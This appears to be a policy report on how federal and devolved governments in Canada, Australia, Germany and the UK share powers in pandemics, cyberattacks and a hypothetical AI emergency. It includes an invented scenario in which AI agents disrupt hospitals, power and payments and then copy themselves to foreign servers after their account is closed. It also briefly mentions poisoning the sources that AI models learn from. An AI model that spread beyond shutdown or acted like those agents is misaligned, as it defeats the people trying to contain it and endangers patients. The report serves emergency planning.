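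The best evidence for decentralisation comes from Jena, a German city that required masks in shops and on public transport from 6 April 2020, weeks before most of the country. In *Face masks considerably reduce COVID-19 cases in Germany*, Mitze and colleagues (2020) compared Jena with a weighted mix of similar districts without the rule. They estimated that masks cut the daily growth in reported infections by around 47%, although their estimates of the reduction in new cases over 20 days ranged from 15% to 75%. The comparison was possible only because districts introduced masks on different days.

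These findings are compatible, because independent regions can discover what works and coordination helps everyone benefit from it. Researchers disagree mainly about which effect was larger, which is hard to tell from death rates. Australia, a federation, had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, but it is also an island that closed its international border early. The United States, another federation, did far worse. Age, health, wealth, travel and the date the virus arrived all affected death rates. Governments also imposed the strictest rules where infections were already rising, which can make good measures look harmful.

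Even the death counts are uncertain. In 2022 the World Health Organization corrected its method and cut its estimate of Germany's excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic from about 195,000 to 122,000. A change that large could alter Germany's place in any ranking of federal and centralised countries by excess deaths.

Trust may have mattered more than the division of powers. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%. Much of the variation between countries remained unexplained. Still, the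 result suggests that a uniform rule may not work in a region where people resent the government that made it.

### What carries over to an AI emergency

Learning from regional differences would be much harder in an AI emergency. Researchers needed about three weeks of infection data to see the effect of Jena's mask requirement. If a faulty model reached every hospital within the same hour, there would be no unaffected region for comparison and no time to wait for results. Regional differences could still help during recovery. One Land might restore its systems from backups while another rebuilt them, and comparing the results could show which method was safer.

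Closing a border would not help either, because software does not travel with people. The nearest equivalent would be a state disconnecting its hospitals from a shared system. Like Western Australia's border closure, that could protect the state but cause trouble for everyone who depended on the connection. A premier would also have to decide before knowing whether the system was dangerous.

The most important difference between COVID-19 and an AI emergency is who holds the useful powers. In 2020 a premier could close schools under existing laws, and local health officials could count the sick. In an AI emergency, the national cyber agency may have the evidence and a company may control the model. Scotland had a similar problem on a smaller scale during the pandemic. Its ministers had the legal power to impose quarantine, but in June and early July 2020 its officials could not check whether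 travellers from abroad were in quarantine, because the Home Office had not given them the security clearance to see passenger details.

Britain's decision not to use Part 2 is weak evidence that ministers would leave it unused in an AI emergency. A sudden attack that closed hospitals would be the kind of no-notice crisis that officials thought the act suited. In a slower emergency, such as months of growing AI-assisted attacks, ministers might again be told that they had time to pass a bill, then run out of time when the attacks suddenly got worse.

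Germany could not simply copy its emergency brake for an AI emergency, because the federation passed the brake under its power over communicable diseases, and the Basic Law gives it no similar power over peacetime disasters. The brake's automatic trigger is more promising. Lawmakers could require federal agencies to share their findings with every Land once a certain number of hospitals reported the same failure. Someone would have to count the failures, as the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, did for infections, but reports of digital failures and of closed hospitals now go to separate situation centres.

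German officials saw the general problem during the pandemic. *Bilanzierung des Bevölkerungsschutzes angesichts der Corona-Pandemie* (2021), a statement to a Bundestag committee on the BBK's plans, called for much earlier and closer cooperation between all levels of government and better ways to exchange data. It did so partly to argue for a larger role for the BBK, but the Scottish example also suggests that such cooperation is needed.

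Canada's consultation shows that 13 governments can respond within hours, but the premiers had already been holding weekly calls and managing the disease for a month. In an AI emergency, they might have to give their views on the first day, before anyone could tell them what had failed. Agreeing in advance who joins the call and which federal agency briefs the premiers would save more time than shortening the consultation.

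Clear public information would matter at least as much in an AI emergency as it did in 2020, because people might also see convincing fake instructions. The inquiry recommended one website where anyone in the UK could look up the rules for their area. The UK Government replied that a single site might not suit every emergency, partly because each government is responsible for its own information and people trust different sources. Several channels would also be safer if an attack took one offline. But people could use them to check a suspicious message only if the UK's four governments kept them consistent. The governments often failed to do this during the pandemic, even though they had months to practise.

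## How have governments shared the response to cyberattacks and digital failures?

Four digital crises since 2017 resemble an AI emergency more than COVID-19 did. Each began in software, disrupted services within hours, and left local staff to repair damage they often could not explain. The specialists who could explain it usually worked for a national agency or a private company.

| Case | What failed | Who led | What came from outside | Duration |
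|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Computers in English and Scottish health services | NHS England and the Scottish Government, separately | Technical advice from the national cyber agency; a private researcher's fix | One week as a major incident in England |
| Anhalt-Bitterfeld, July 2021 | A German district's administration | The district | Federal and Land specialists, a private company, soldiers | More than 207 days |
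| Newfoundland and Labrador, October 2021 | Most of the province's health computer systems | The provincial government | Federal cyber specialists and police, private companies | Weeks for the main systems |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide | In Australia, each organisation for its own computers, with Commonwealth coordination | A corrected update from CrowdStrike | Hours to about ten days |

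### The district that declared a disaster

Anhalt-Bitterfeld is a rural district in the German Land of Saxony-Anhalt. In early July 2021, criminals infected its computers with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attackers can demand money to unlock it. GRC World Forums dates the infection to 5 July, but suresecure, a security company that worked on the response, gives 6 July. The district took its critical systems off the network to limit the damage, and staff could then communicate only by phone, fax and post. Claims Journal (2021) reported that the district, which had 157,000 residents, could not pay welfare benefits.

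On 9 July the district administrator declared a disaster, the first time a German district had done so over a cyberattack. DW's *Rural German district declares disaster after cyberattack* (2021) reported that the declaration gave the district access to federal aid, and that the district expected to be offline for a week or more. The BSI, the federal cyber agency, sent a crisis team. Specialists from the Land joined it, while suresecure's staff reconstructed the attack and set up emergency operations. The district also called in the armed forces.

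Help arrived quickly, but recovery took months. Services for residents were unavailable or limited for more than 207 days, according to the BSI's 2022 annual report, as quoted in The Record's *German cyber agency warns threat situation is ‘higher than ever’*. According to DW's *Cyber attack leads to state of emergency* (2023), the district lost 20 years of official emails, and its cash registers and alarm systems failed.

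It is less clear how much the declaration itself achieved. Article 35 of the Basic Law allows German agencies to lend each other experts without a declaration. The federal guide for municipalities, BBK and BSI's *Kommunale IT-Krisen* (2026), sets a different test for hands-on help. The BSI may help restore systems in exceptional cases, such as a technically unusual attack or one where the public has a special interest in a quick recovery. A common ransomware infection does not usually qualify, even in a municipality, unless it affects the critical services of an infrastructure operator. Otherwise the BSI can give written advice, introduce the municipality to forensic experts and discuss what to do, as far as its staff have time.

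A disaster declaration could help a district show that the public needs a quick recovery, but the guide does not require one. A district in the same position today might receive a list of approved companies instead of a federal team. That policy is reasonable while attacks are scattered, because the BSI could not rebuild every town hall's network. If AI let criminals attack 50 districts in a month, the federal team would be even harder to get, and the districts would compete for the same private specialists.

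The guide also suggests asking neighbouring municipalities for staff or for temporary use of their services. This works only if the neighbours have different suppliers. The annual report from BSI (2024) lists a ransomware attack on a municipal IT company among its selected incidents. The best-known attack of that kind struck Südwestfalen-IT in October 2023 and disrupted more than 70 municipalities in North Rhine-Westphalia. Residents of one town often could not register a car in the next, because its office had lost the same software.

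Saxony-Anhalt has since expanded its own capacity to respond to cyberattacks. Its first cybersecurity strategy, *Cybersicherheitsstrategie für das Land Sachsen-Anhalt* (Ministerium für Infrastruktur und Digitales, 2026), describes CERT Nord, an emergency team that it shares with Schleswig-Holstein, Hamburg and Bremen. The team answers calls around the clock and can have certified contractors on site within 24 hours of a severe incident. It opened to Saxony-Anhalt's municipalities only in early 2025, three and a half years after the Anhalt-Bitterfeld attack. The Land also keeps spare equipment for organisations that lose their own.

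The Land has not yet created its own incident response team. The planned team would receive reports from the Land's direct administration and exchange information with other public-sector teams. The strategy's reporting duties also apply to important bodies in the Land's own administration, so a district could still be the only authority that knew about a new kind of failure.

### A province that kept control

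In Newfoundland and Labrador, the provincial government was responsible for both the hospitals and the agency that ran most of their computers. On 15 October 2021, attackers entered the health network with a user's stolen login details. They moved through it and copied data for two weeks before ransomware shut systems down on 30 October. Hospital staff went back to paper and cancelled thousands of appointments, including some for chemotherapy. Emergency care continued, and the main systems returned over the following weeks.

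The province led the response throughout, as was normal in Canada. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the federal police assisted, and the province hired private specialists. The province could move patients, reassign staff and decide which hospital to reconnect first. It needed outsiders mainly to investigate the intrusion and confirm that the restored systems were safe.

In May 2023 the province's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner reported that the health bodies had lacked reasonable security, although officials had known about weaknesses before the attack. The attackers had obtained personal information about the large majority of the province's people. The office also criticised the government for taking some 16 months to tell them that the attack involved ransomware. The government said that it had followed security advice. It had confirmed the ransomware in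 March 2023, when it put the cost of the attack at almost 16 million Canadian dollars.

Secrecy can be justified while attackers are still in a network or investigators are tracking them. But residents needed to know what kind of criminals might have their health records, and other provinces could have used the same information to check their own hospitals. Specialists could have passed technical warnings to those hospitals confidentially before any public announcement.

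The two weeks before 30 October were the best chance to prevent the damage. A national agency that monitored many networks might have recognised the intruders' methods, but only if the province had been sending it data. The province could share such data and keep control of its hospitals, but there would need to be agreement beforehand on what the federal specialists could see, especially where patient records were involved.

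### WannaCry in England and Scotland

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began to spread between computers around the world without anyone opening an email or clicking on a link. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. In England, it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The National Audit Office (NAO), which examined the response that October, counted 37 trusts with infected computers. Most of the other disrupted trusts had lost services because they disconnected systems as a precaution. The ransomware also infected 595 general practices.

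NHS England, the body that oversaw health services there, declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and became the central coordinator at 6.45 p.m. The same day, a private security researcher registered a web address he had found in the malware's code, and doing so happened to stop the malware from spreading. NHS England ended the major incident a week later. By then, hospitals had probably cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, of which the NAO could identify almost 7,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care.

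The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it with local organisations. According to the NAO, it was not immediately clear who should lead. Some hospitals reported the attack to the police, some to NHS bodies and others to the national cyber agency. Many could not use email, because the malware had locked it or they had switched it off as a precaution. They could therefore miss emailed advice, and staff shared information by phone and on WhatsApp instead.

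Scotland ran its own response. The malware affected 11 of the 14 regional health boards, the ambulance service and a national support body. Nicola Sturgeon, then first minister, held a resilience meeting that Friday, and the UK government's COBR committee met the next day. Scottish ministers could direct the health boards without asking the UK government. Like English officials, they relied on the NCSC for much of their technical information, because cybersecurity expertise on that scale existed only at UK level. The health services in Wales and Northern Ireland were largely unaffected.

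Delay can also occur without divided government, as the confusion in England shows. Every public body involved answered to UK ministers or worked within the same health service, but they still had to work out who was in charge. NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had warned trusts in March and April about the flaw that WannaCry later used, but the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its security advice.

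National agencies had one clear advantage in their contacts with specialists in other countries, a network that a health board in Lanarkshire could not build for itself. Chatham House cites the WannaCry response as an example of technical experts exchanging information directly, outside ordinary diplomacy. But the experts' findings still had to reach a hospital that might have turned off its email. Attribution came too late to guide the response. The UK government publicly blamed North Korean attackers only months later, after the hospitals had reopened.

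### CrowdStrike and Australia's coordination

A faulty software update, not an attack, caused the outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent the update to its customers just after 2 p.m. in Sydney, and it made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had already failed. A crashed machine often could not download the correction, so someone had to restart it by hand, and large organisations had thousands of machines to fix.

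In Australia, the failure closed supermarket checkouts, delayed flights and disrupted banks and broadcasters, although the emergency telephone line kept working. That evening, the Commonwealth brought together officials, affected companies and CrowdStrike through the National Coordination Mechanism. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, Michelle McGuinness, told the public there was no sign of an attack. State agencies and private companies repaired their own machines, and some set their own priorities, such as reopening a hospital clinic before an office.

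No government had to force CrowdStrike to help. The company had strong commercial reasons to explain the fault quickly, and it published a technical analysis within weeks. The outage was therefore a relatively easy test of coordination. If an AI developer did not understand why its model was failing, or feared that admitting the fault would destroy its business, officials in the same meeting could talk for hours without learning what to tell hospitals.

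The 2018 version of the *Cyber Incident Management Arrangements for Australian Governments* is an agreement on how to divide the response to cyberattacks and accidental faults. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a Commonwealth body, may declare a "national cyber incident" after consulting the cyber officials of the affected states, which can also ask for a declaration. A declaration activates a committee of Commonwealth, state and territory cyber officials. The committee helps them share information and expertise, while each state controls its own response.

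The agreement lets states use different strategies if an incident affects them differently. That would be useful if an AI fault stopped surgery in one state and delayed office work in another. The agreement also says that the Cyber Security Centre will lend technical staff where practicable, but the Centre may not be able to help every state if they all ask at once. Officials decide case by case when a national cyber incident has become a full crisis, because there is no fixed threshold. They could therefore spend the first hours debating how to classify the incident while the failures spread.

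The BSI included the outage among the selected incidents in its 2024 report on IT security in Germany. In Schleswig-Holstein, the university hospital cancelled planned operations at its sites in Kiel and Lübeck. The hospital had to decide which patients could wait, a decision neither the BSI nor CrowdStrike could have made for it.

### Where the time went

In cyberattacks and digital failures, a central agency or a company often has the technical expertise and intelligence, while the damaged services are local or regional. Passing information between them causes delays. English hospitals did not know whom to call, and the public in Newfoundland and Labrador waited more than a year for basic facts.

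Even so, poor handovers do not account for most of the lost time. Anhalt-Bitterfeld had federal specialists within days but still needed about seven months to recover. CrowdStrike explained its fault within hours, but staff then had to go from one computer to the next. Both recoveries were short of people to do the repairs. Better backups and more trained technicians could have shortened the disruption considerably, while a faster meeting between ministers would have changed little.

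A slow handover does the most harm while the danger is still spreading. During WannaCry, a clear instruction in the first hour could have protected hospitals that the malware had not reached. In an AI emergency, the danger might keep spreading for longer. An attacker's software could change its methods after each defence, or a faulty model could give dangerous advice in a new form after its developer thought the problem was fixed. Specialists would then need to keep sending local staff new instructions, based on repeated reports from the wards.

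### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

The attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026 put more pressure on that exchange. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap, open AI models or with illegally resold access to commercial models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Ordering one developer to withdraw its model would therefore have stopped only some of the attackers.

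The NCSC found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks, but many municipalities lack the IT staff to apply it. BBK and BSI list weaknesses that make municipalities easy targets, including simple passwords, late software updates and backups that an intruder can reach with an administrator's account. When an AI tool can try thousands of networks in a night, attackers are much less likely to overlook a council that is two months behind on its updates.

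National agencies can describe the threat, but they seldom have the power or the staff to fix every local network. In the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, the Ministerium für Infrastruktur und Digitales pays the full cost of advice for municipalities that want to set up proper security management. The programme began with three municipalities and has been open to all 133 since 2025. Towns that can keep attackers out have less need for a federal response team. In its strategy, the state also expects threats to become more complex because of AI agents and the use of AI to exploit software flaws.

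On the evidence made public so far, none of the reported attacks has been an AI emergency as this report uses the term. They affect a hospital or town hall in much the same way as ordinary ransomware. But more of them could happen at once, which would test every plan's assumption that a national team has time to help.

### Who learned about the weakness in cryptography?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No regional government could have discovered these weaknesses for itself. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer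 American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

The companies told the US government first. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. The US also briefed Britain's cyber agency. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat either.

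In the known sequence of warnings, two companies told the US government, which told the British government, and the warning then reached everyone else. Canada and Australia may have received confidential briefings, since they belong to the same intelligence-sharing group as the US and Britain. Germany is not in that group but could have heard through other channels. No province, state, Land or devolved government appears in the public sequence, and it is unknown whether any of them was warned before the announcement.

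Limiting who knew about the weakness made sense because a precise description could help attackers exploit it, and every additional briefing would have made a leak more likely. Because there was no immediate danger, a hospital manager in Manitoba or Bavaria lost little by learning about it from the news.

But regional governments will have to do much of the repair. Their hospitals, courts and benefit offices use cryptography in web pages, medical devices and stored records, and often have no complete list of where they use it. Because nobody has named the algorithms, officials cannot yet tell which of these systems to replace first. A national agency could tell regional governments which kinds of system need the new standards soonest, without revealing the weakness. If a later discovery did pose an immediate threat, the agency would need security-cleared contacts in every region who could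 start work before the public announcement.

### Who would speak to the public?

Someone also has to tell people what is happening before convincing false information spreads. In February 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, called for a separate government strategy for AI information threats in a crisis. Its researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident, according to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026). They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which such threats played a part, including the Southport murders in England and the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia.

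Besides fake videos, the methods included networks of AI-driven accounts that imitated human users and false material planted in the sources that AI models learn from. A person who asked a chatbot about the crisis might then receive the false version without seeing the original post. The researchers linked the activity to domestic groups and hostile foreign networks. In some cases misleading material had complicated police work and encouraged violence. A list of 15 crises shows that the problem recurs, but not how much of the violence would have happened without AI.

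CETaS wants the UK government to set indicators and severity thresholds for when to escalate the response to a false story, and to agree in advance how AI companies will share data. It also wants the companies to display prominent warnings when users ask chatbots about events that are still unfolding. Horton reports that the researchers thought chatbots could also help by spreading accurate official information. This would work only if officials had already published accurate information.

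After the Southport murders, the local police were the first officials to speak publicly. They said that a name circulating online for the suspect was false, but rioting began that evening. Rules that protect a fair trial limited what the police could reveal about the real suspect. A national minister who spoke sooner would have faced the same rules and might have known less about events in the town.

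Australia's 2018 cyber agreement offers a sensible way to divide public communication. The *Cyber Incident Management Arrangements for Australian Governments* make the Cyber Security Centre responsible for the Commonwealth's public information and for key messages that states can build into their own. The states inform their residents, and the joint committee oversees consistency. In an AI emergency, the national agency could explain which system had failed and whether it was safe to use, while the states could tell residents which hospitals were open and where to go for help.

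This division would fail if the local authority had lost its usual means of communication, as Anhalt-Bitterfeld had. Such a district could not easily correct a fake evacuation order spreading online. It would need to have arranged beforehand for a neighbouring district or the Land to publish on its behalf, and residents would need to know where to find those messages.

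## How would the same AI emergency unfold in each country?

In this invented scenario, AI agents begin to disrupt hospital computers in two regions, electricity distribution in a third and card payments nationwide at 7 a.m. on a Monday in February. The agents run on a model that a company hosts abroad. Nobody knows who started them or whether that person intended the damage. Fake official messages also start to spread that morning.

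In each version of the emergency, hospitals fail in two parts of the country and the power fails in a third, while every parliament is sitting. In Canada, hospitals fail in Ontario and Manitoba, and the blackout is in Alberta. In Australia, hospitals fail in New South Wales and Queensland, and the blackout is in Victoria. In Germany, hospitals fail in Saxony and Brandenburg, and the blackout is in Bavaria. In the UK, hospitals fail in Scotland and Wales, and the blackout is in Northern Ireland, the only devolved nation that controls most of its own electricity supply.

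### Hour 1

At 8 a.m., nurses cannot open patient records, a power company has lost control of some equipment, and shops are turning away customers whose cards do not work. These look like unrelated faults. In all four countries, hospital managers, power engineers and banks are in charge. They can disconnect their own systems without a minister's order, and they explain the trouble to their patients and customers.

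The national cyber agency may hear from the power company and the banks before it hears from the hospitals. In Germany, the BSI would receive these reports, while the federal–Länder situation centre in Bonn would hear from Saxony and Brandenburg. NEMA's situation room in Australia and Canada's Government Operations Centre also depend on what the regions tell them. In the UK, the Scottish and Welsh governments would each learn about their own hospitals first. At this stage, nobody has enough evidence to justify a declaration, and no legislature or court has a role.

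### Hour 6

By 1 p.m. much of the third region has no electricity, and ambulances are driving past closed emergency departments. Specialists find the same AI agents in all the affected systems and trace them to the hosting company. A fake health ministry notice tells people the tap water is unsafe.

Regional governments now have good reason to use their own powers. Ontario's premier, acting alone, can declare an emergency for up to 72 hours, and Alberta can require engineers to help. New South Wales can declare a state of emergency, and Queensland can declare a disaster if patients have come to harm. German districts can declare disasters too. Ministers in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast have no comparable general power, although all three control their health services.

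At the national level, Canada's prime minister would probably convene the Incident Response Group. Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator would lead the federal government's response, and NEMA would bring the states and companies together. In the UK, COBR would meet, and its chair would decide whether to invite the devolved ministers. German federal agencies would offer advice and staff, but the Länder would run the response.

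Officials at these meetings could lose time debating what to call the crisis instead of responding to it. According to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), this happened in three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, because there were no agreed triggers for a national crisis.

Of the four countries, Australia could most readily give orders to companies. Its Home Affairs department could, with ministerial approval, order a hospital or power company to isolate its systems, but only if the operator could not or would not deal with the problem itself. In Germany, the BSI could order operators to take protective measures. Canada's federal government could direct banks once Bill C-8 was in force and cabinet had designated them, but it could not use the bill to direct hospitals. British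 ministers could direct regulated companies on national security grounds once the powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill applied.

Regional governments are best placed to tell people which hospitals are open, while the national cyber agency can explain what has failed. Both need a channel that people trust more than the fakes. The UK government can send alerts to mobile phones, and Germany's BBK has a warning app. During storms in January 2026, the Cabinet Office issued two alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. Participants in research by Shamir and colleagues found specific, practical information for the people most exposed more useful than a broad warning.

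### Day 1

On Tuesday morning, each national government has to decide whether to use exceptional powers. The Canadian cabinet has the hardest decision. Sabotage could justify a public order emergency. The false messages suggest that somebody means harm, but they are poor evidence that anyone planned the damage, because an opportunist could have written them after the hospitals failed. Cabinet would also have to show that the provinces could not cope, even with federal help. After the January 2026 appeal ruling, it would probably rely on provincial declarations and ordinary federal powers for at least another day.

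Australia's prime minister could obtain a national emergency declaration without knowing the cause, but would gain little power from it. The German cabinet could already send federal police and soldiers because the danger affects more than one state. UK ministers could make emergency regulations for all the affected services at once, and would have a much stronger case for them than they had in the pandemic.

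All four governments would contact the hosting company and ask its home government for help. The European Commission could also start a formal process to restrict the model if it was on the EU market, but the necessary tests might take longer than the emergency. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that governments relied on the developer's own account and could not confidently assess the risk. A minister might therefore have to rely on the developer's word when telling the public whether the model was safe.

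### Day 3

By Thursday the hosting company has closed the attackers' account, but copies of the agents have appeared on servers in another country. Most homes have electricity again. Hospitals are still using paper records, and ward staff are the people most likely to notice a new kind of failure.

The first legal time limits now expire. The Ontario premier's 72 hours end that afternoon, so the emergency can continue only if the provincial cabinet has taken over. Under Germany's new cyber defence law, once in force, an urgent order that senior police officials made on Monday to collect data from a private device would lapse unless a court had confirmed it.

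If the Australian government has raised the crisis to its highest tier, NEMA now coordinates the response, whatever the hazard, and the prime minister is the lead minister. In Canada and Germany, regional leaders remain the main source of news about services. In the UK, the prime minister and the devolved first ministers might all give daily briefings, which would help only if they gave the same instructions. In all four countries, a company that considered an order unlawful could challenge it in court, but would probably have to decide whether to obey before a judge ruled.

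### Day 7

A week after the first failures, payment cards work again and hospitals are reconnecting their systems in stages. Investigators still do not know who was responsible. Health officials lead most of the remaining work because they must decide which wards can safely return to normal.

If UK ministers made emergency regulations on Tuesday, both houses would have to approve them by the following Tuesday or they would lapse. A Canadian declaration made the same day would also go to a parliamentary vote, and either house could end it. The Australian Parliament could question ministers but could not disallow a national emergency declaration. In Germany, the Bundesrat could demand an end to the federal deployment, while the district disaster declarations would stay in force until local officials ended them.

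Companies may be less willing to help by this point. A bank that cooperated on Monday might object to another week of inspections or to handing over customer data. Australian officials could rely on an approval for up to 20 days, so they would have more time to settle such a dispute than British ministers whose regulations Parliament had not yet approved.

### Day 30

After a month, hospitals are working through a backlog of cancelled operations, and intelligence agencies disagree about who launched the agents. The UK's emergency regulations from the first Tuesday will soon expire unless the government renews them, and so will any Canadian public order emergency declared that day. Australia's national declaration could run for another two months, but its first approvals for orders to companies would have ended.

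Recovery now depends mostly on regional staff and money. German districts could keep their disaster declarations in force if the legal test was still met. Anhalt-Bitterfeld's experience suggests that some services might take months to return. Ministers would speak less often, but officials would still need to correct old false messages that had started circulating again. If Canada had declared an emergency, an inquiry would follow soon after it ended. A court ruling could take far longer, as it did in the convoy case.

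### The answers by country

| Task | Canada | Australia | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Provinces, banks and the federal Cyber Centre | States, NEMA's situation room and the national Cyber Security Centre | Länder through the Bonn centre; operators through the BSI | Devolved health services, companies and the NCSC |
| Lead | Provinces for hospitals and power; Ottawa for payments | States; for the Commonwealth, the Cyber Coordinator, then NEMA at the highest tier | Districts and Land ministries, with federal support | Devolved governments for their services; probably the Cabinet Office at UK level |
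| Declare | Provinces; federal cabinet if it meets the strict national test | States; Governor-General on the prime minister's decision | Districts; federal deployment across Länder needs no declaration | No separate declaration; UK ministers can make emergency regulations |
| Order a company | Provinces within their borders; Ottawa in federal fields once Bill C-8 applies | Home Affairs, with its minister's approval, for critical assets in Australia | BSI for operators; European Commission for the model's provider | UK ministers through emergency regulations, or national security directions once the cyber bill applies |
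| Speak to the public | Provinces on services; federal agencies on the attack | States on services; Commonwealth on the attack | Districts and Länder; BBK through its app | Each government for its services; UK government through phone alerts |
| Legislature and courts | Both houses vote on a national declaration; courts can review it | Parliament cannot disallow the declaration; courts can review orders | Bundesrat can end the deployment; courts confirm some police measures | Both houses must approve regulations within seven days; courts can quash them |

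### Where the countries differ most

Not knowing who or what caused the emergency creates the most legal trouble in Canada. Cabinet must choose a kind of emergency before it can act, and the evidence for sabotage might also fit an AI agent that went wrong. German districts can ignore the cause, but the federal police and intelligence services cannot. In Australia and the UK, ministers can use their main emergency powers based on the harm, whatever caused it.

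A national declaration or set of regulations would also have very different effects in each country. UK ministers could direct the hospitals in Scotland and Wales, and in some kinds of emergency a Canadian cabinet could direct people to provide essential services. An Australian declaration would change little, because the relevant power in this scenario comes from the country's infrastructure law. Germany's peacetime rules let the federal government send people to help, but they don't put a Land's disaster staff under federal command.

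Parliaments would become involved at different times. British and Canadian ministers can act first but must soon win a vote in parliament, whereas an Australian prime minister never has to. In Germany, the Bundestag must approve the strongest powers by a two-thirds vote before the government can use them. This requirement protects the Länder well, but it makes those powers of little use six hours into the emergency.

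Germany could ask the European Commission to use its powers over the model's foreign provider, while the other three governments would mostly have to work through customers, suppliers and internet companies in their own territory. This difference is smaller by day 3, because copies of the agents are then running on servers whose owners may ignore all four governments and the Commission.

### Two leaders, or none

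In Australia, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the energy minister could both claim the lead, but NEMA would coordinate until they agreed. Germany has no equivalent rule for deciding between its federal agencies. The BSI and the Bonn situation centre could each hold half of the evidence, while police in three Länder investigated the same attack.

Responsibilities overlap most awkwardly in Northern Ireland, where who leads depends on whether the attackers are terrorists. If nobody knows who the attackers are, officials in Belfast and London could each wait for the other to act or give conflicting instructions. In Canada, the Cyber Centre could lead the technical investigation, but no federal plan names a lead agency for an AI emergency as a whole.

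Some problems could end up with no one in charge. If the payment system failed, banks and their regulators would repair it, but it might be unclear who should help people who cannot buy food or medicine in the meantime. A Bavarian district might be unable to declare a disaster over failed payments alone, and in Canada, banks are under federal jurisdiction but most local services are not. Similarly, a regional health ministry can deny a false notice that carries its name, but it may assume that the national cyber agency is dealing with the campaign behind it.

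Specialists would also be scarce. Each German Land can decide which of its own hospitals to restore first, but cannot choose between its hospitals and its neighbour's. In practice the BSI would make that choice by deciding where to send its staff. Australian officials could discuss the same choice through the National Coordination Mechanism, but its chair cannot impose a decision. COBR could decide more easily where to send UK specialists, as long as the devolved governments had told it what they needed.

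### If one fact changed

If the harm stayed in one region, the Canadian and German federal governments would have much less power to act. Ottawa could not declare a public welfare or public order emergency for Ontario unless the province indicated that it could not cope. The German cabinet could not send forces without a request, because that requires danger to more than one Land. An Australian state would lead the response and could ask the Commonwealth for help. UK ministers could still make emergency regulations for Scotland alone, because serious danger to one devolved nation is enough.

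Suppose instead that investigators identified a hostile state on day 3, while hospital nurses were still copying drug doses by hand. Canada's cabinet could consider declaring an international emergency, which carries wider powers over industry, if the attack amounted to coercion or serious force. The German government could ask the Bundestag to declare a state of tension, although an attack that destroyed nothing would probably not justify a state of defence. The UK's new power to direct companies for national security would fit this case much better. Australia's powers would change little because they do not depend on who was responsible.

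Suppose national specialists want every hospital to disconnect its records system, but one regional government refuses because surgeons need the records. In Canada, Manitoba could probably keep its hospitals' systems connected, because the federal cyber bill does not cover hospitals and the federal cabinet cannot normally use an emergency declaration to override an unwilling province. In the UK, ministers could use emergency regulations to override the Scottish Government.

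Neither the German nor the Australian central government could simply take over the hospitals, but both could use their cybersecurity laws to give some of them direct orders. Germany's BSI could order a hospital operator in Saxony to act. Australia's Home Affairs department could order a Queensland hospital with an intensive care unit to disconnect, if the order met the law's conditions and did not interfere too far with the state's ability to govern. A veto over emergency powers therefore gives a region less protection than it appears to when a separate law lets the central government direct the hospital. The central government would still need the region's help, because its own officials could not find beds for the patients whose operations the hospital had to cancel.

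### What have governments rehearsed?

Germany has come closest to rehearsing the government side of this scenario. Its national exercise series, LÜKEX, brings together the federation, the Länder and other organisations. The 2023 exercise simulated a cyberattack on government. According to the German disaster-reduction committee DKKV, it lasted two days and involved all the Länder. *Krisenmanagement in Deutschland* (2024) reports that more than 60 ministries, agencies and other participants practised keeping the state running, and that the BBK published an evaluation the following June. The exercise is relevant to a district that has lost its email, but it focused on the state's own functions, whereas the invented scenario begins in hospitals, power networks and banks.

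The LÜKEX 26 exercise, held from 4 to 6 November 2026, simulated a long heatwave after years of too little rain and did not involve AI (Möller, *LÜKEX 26*, 2026). Behörden Spiegel (2026) counted more than 150 organisations, including about 55 ministries from ten Länder and more than 20 federal authorities taking an active part. Around 70 more planned to follow the exercise and use it to improve their own crisis management. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, concluded that the state's authorities were well prepared (StMI, *Herrmann zieht Bilanz zur LÜKEX 26*, 2026). This was a participant's early assessment, and a heatwave gives governments days of warning that AI agents would not.

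Britain's largest recent exercise, Pegasus, simulated a pandemic. It involved every UK government department, the devolved governments and local resilience forums, with core days on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). In Hansard's *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026), a minister told the Lords that the aim was to learn who was responsible for what and when, and "where there are holes that we need to fill". The Cabinet Office planned to publish its report on the exercise in winter 2026. The core days were weeks apart, which suited a pandemic, but officials in an AI emergency could have to make the same decisions within hours.

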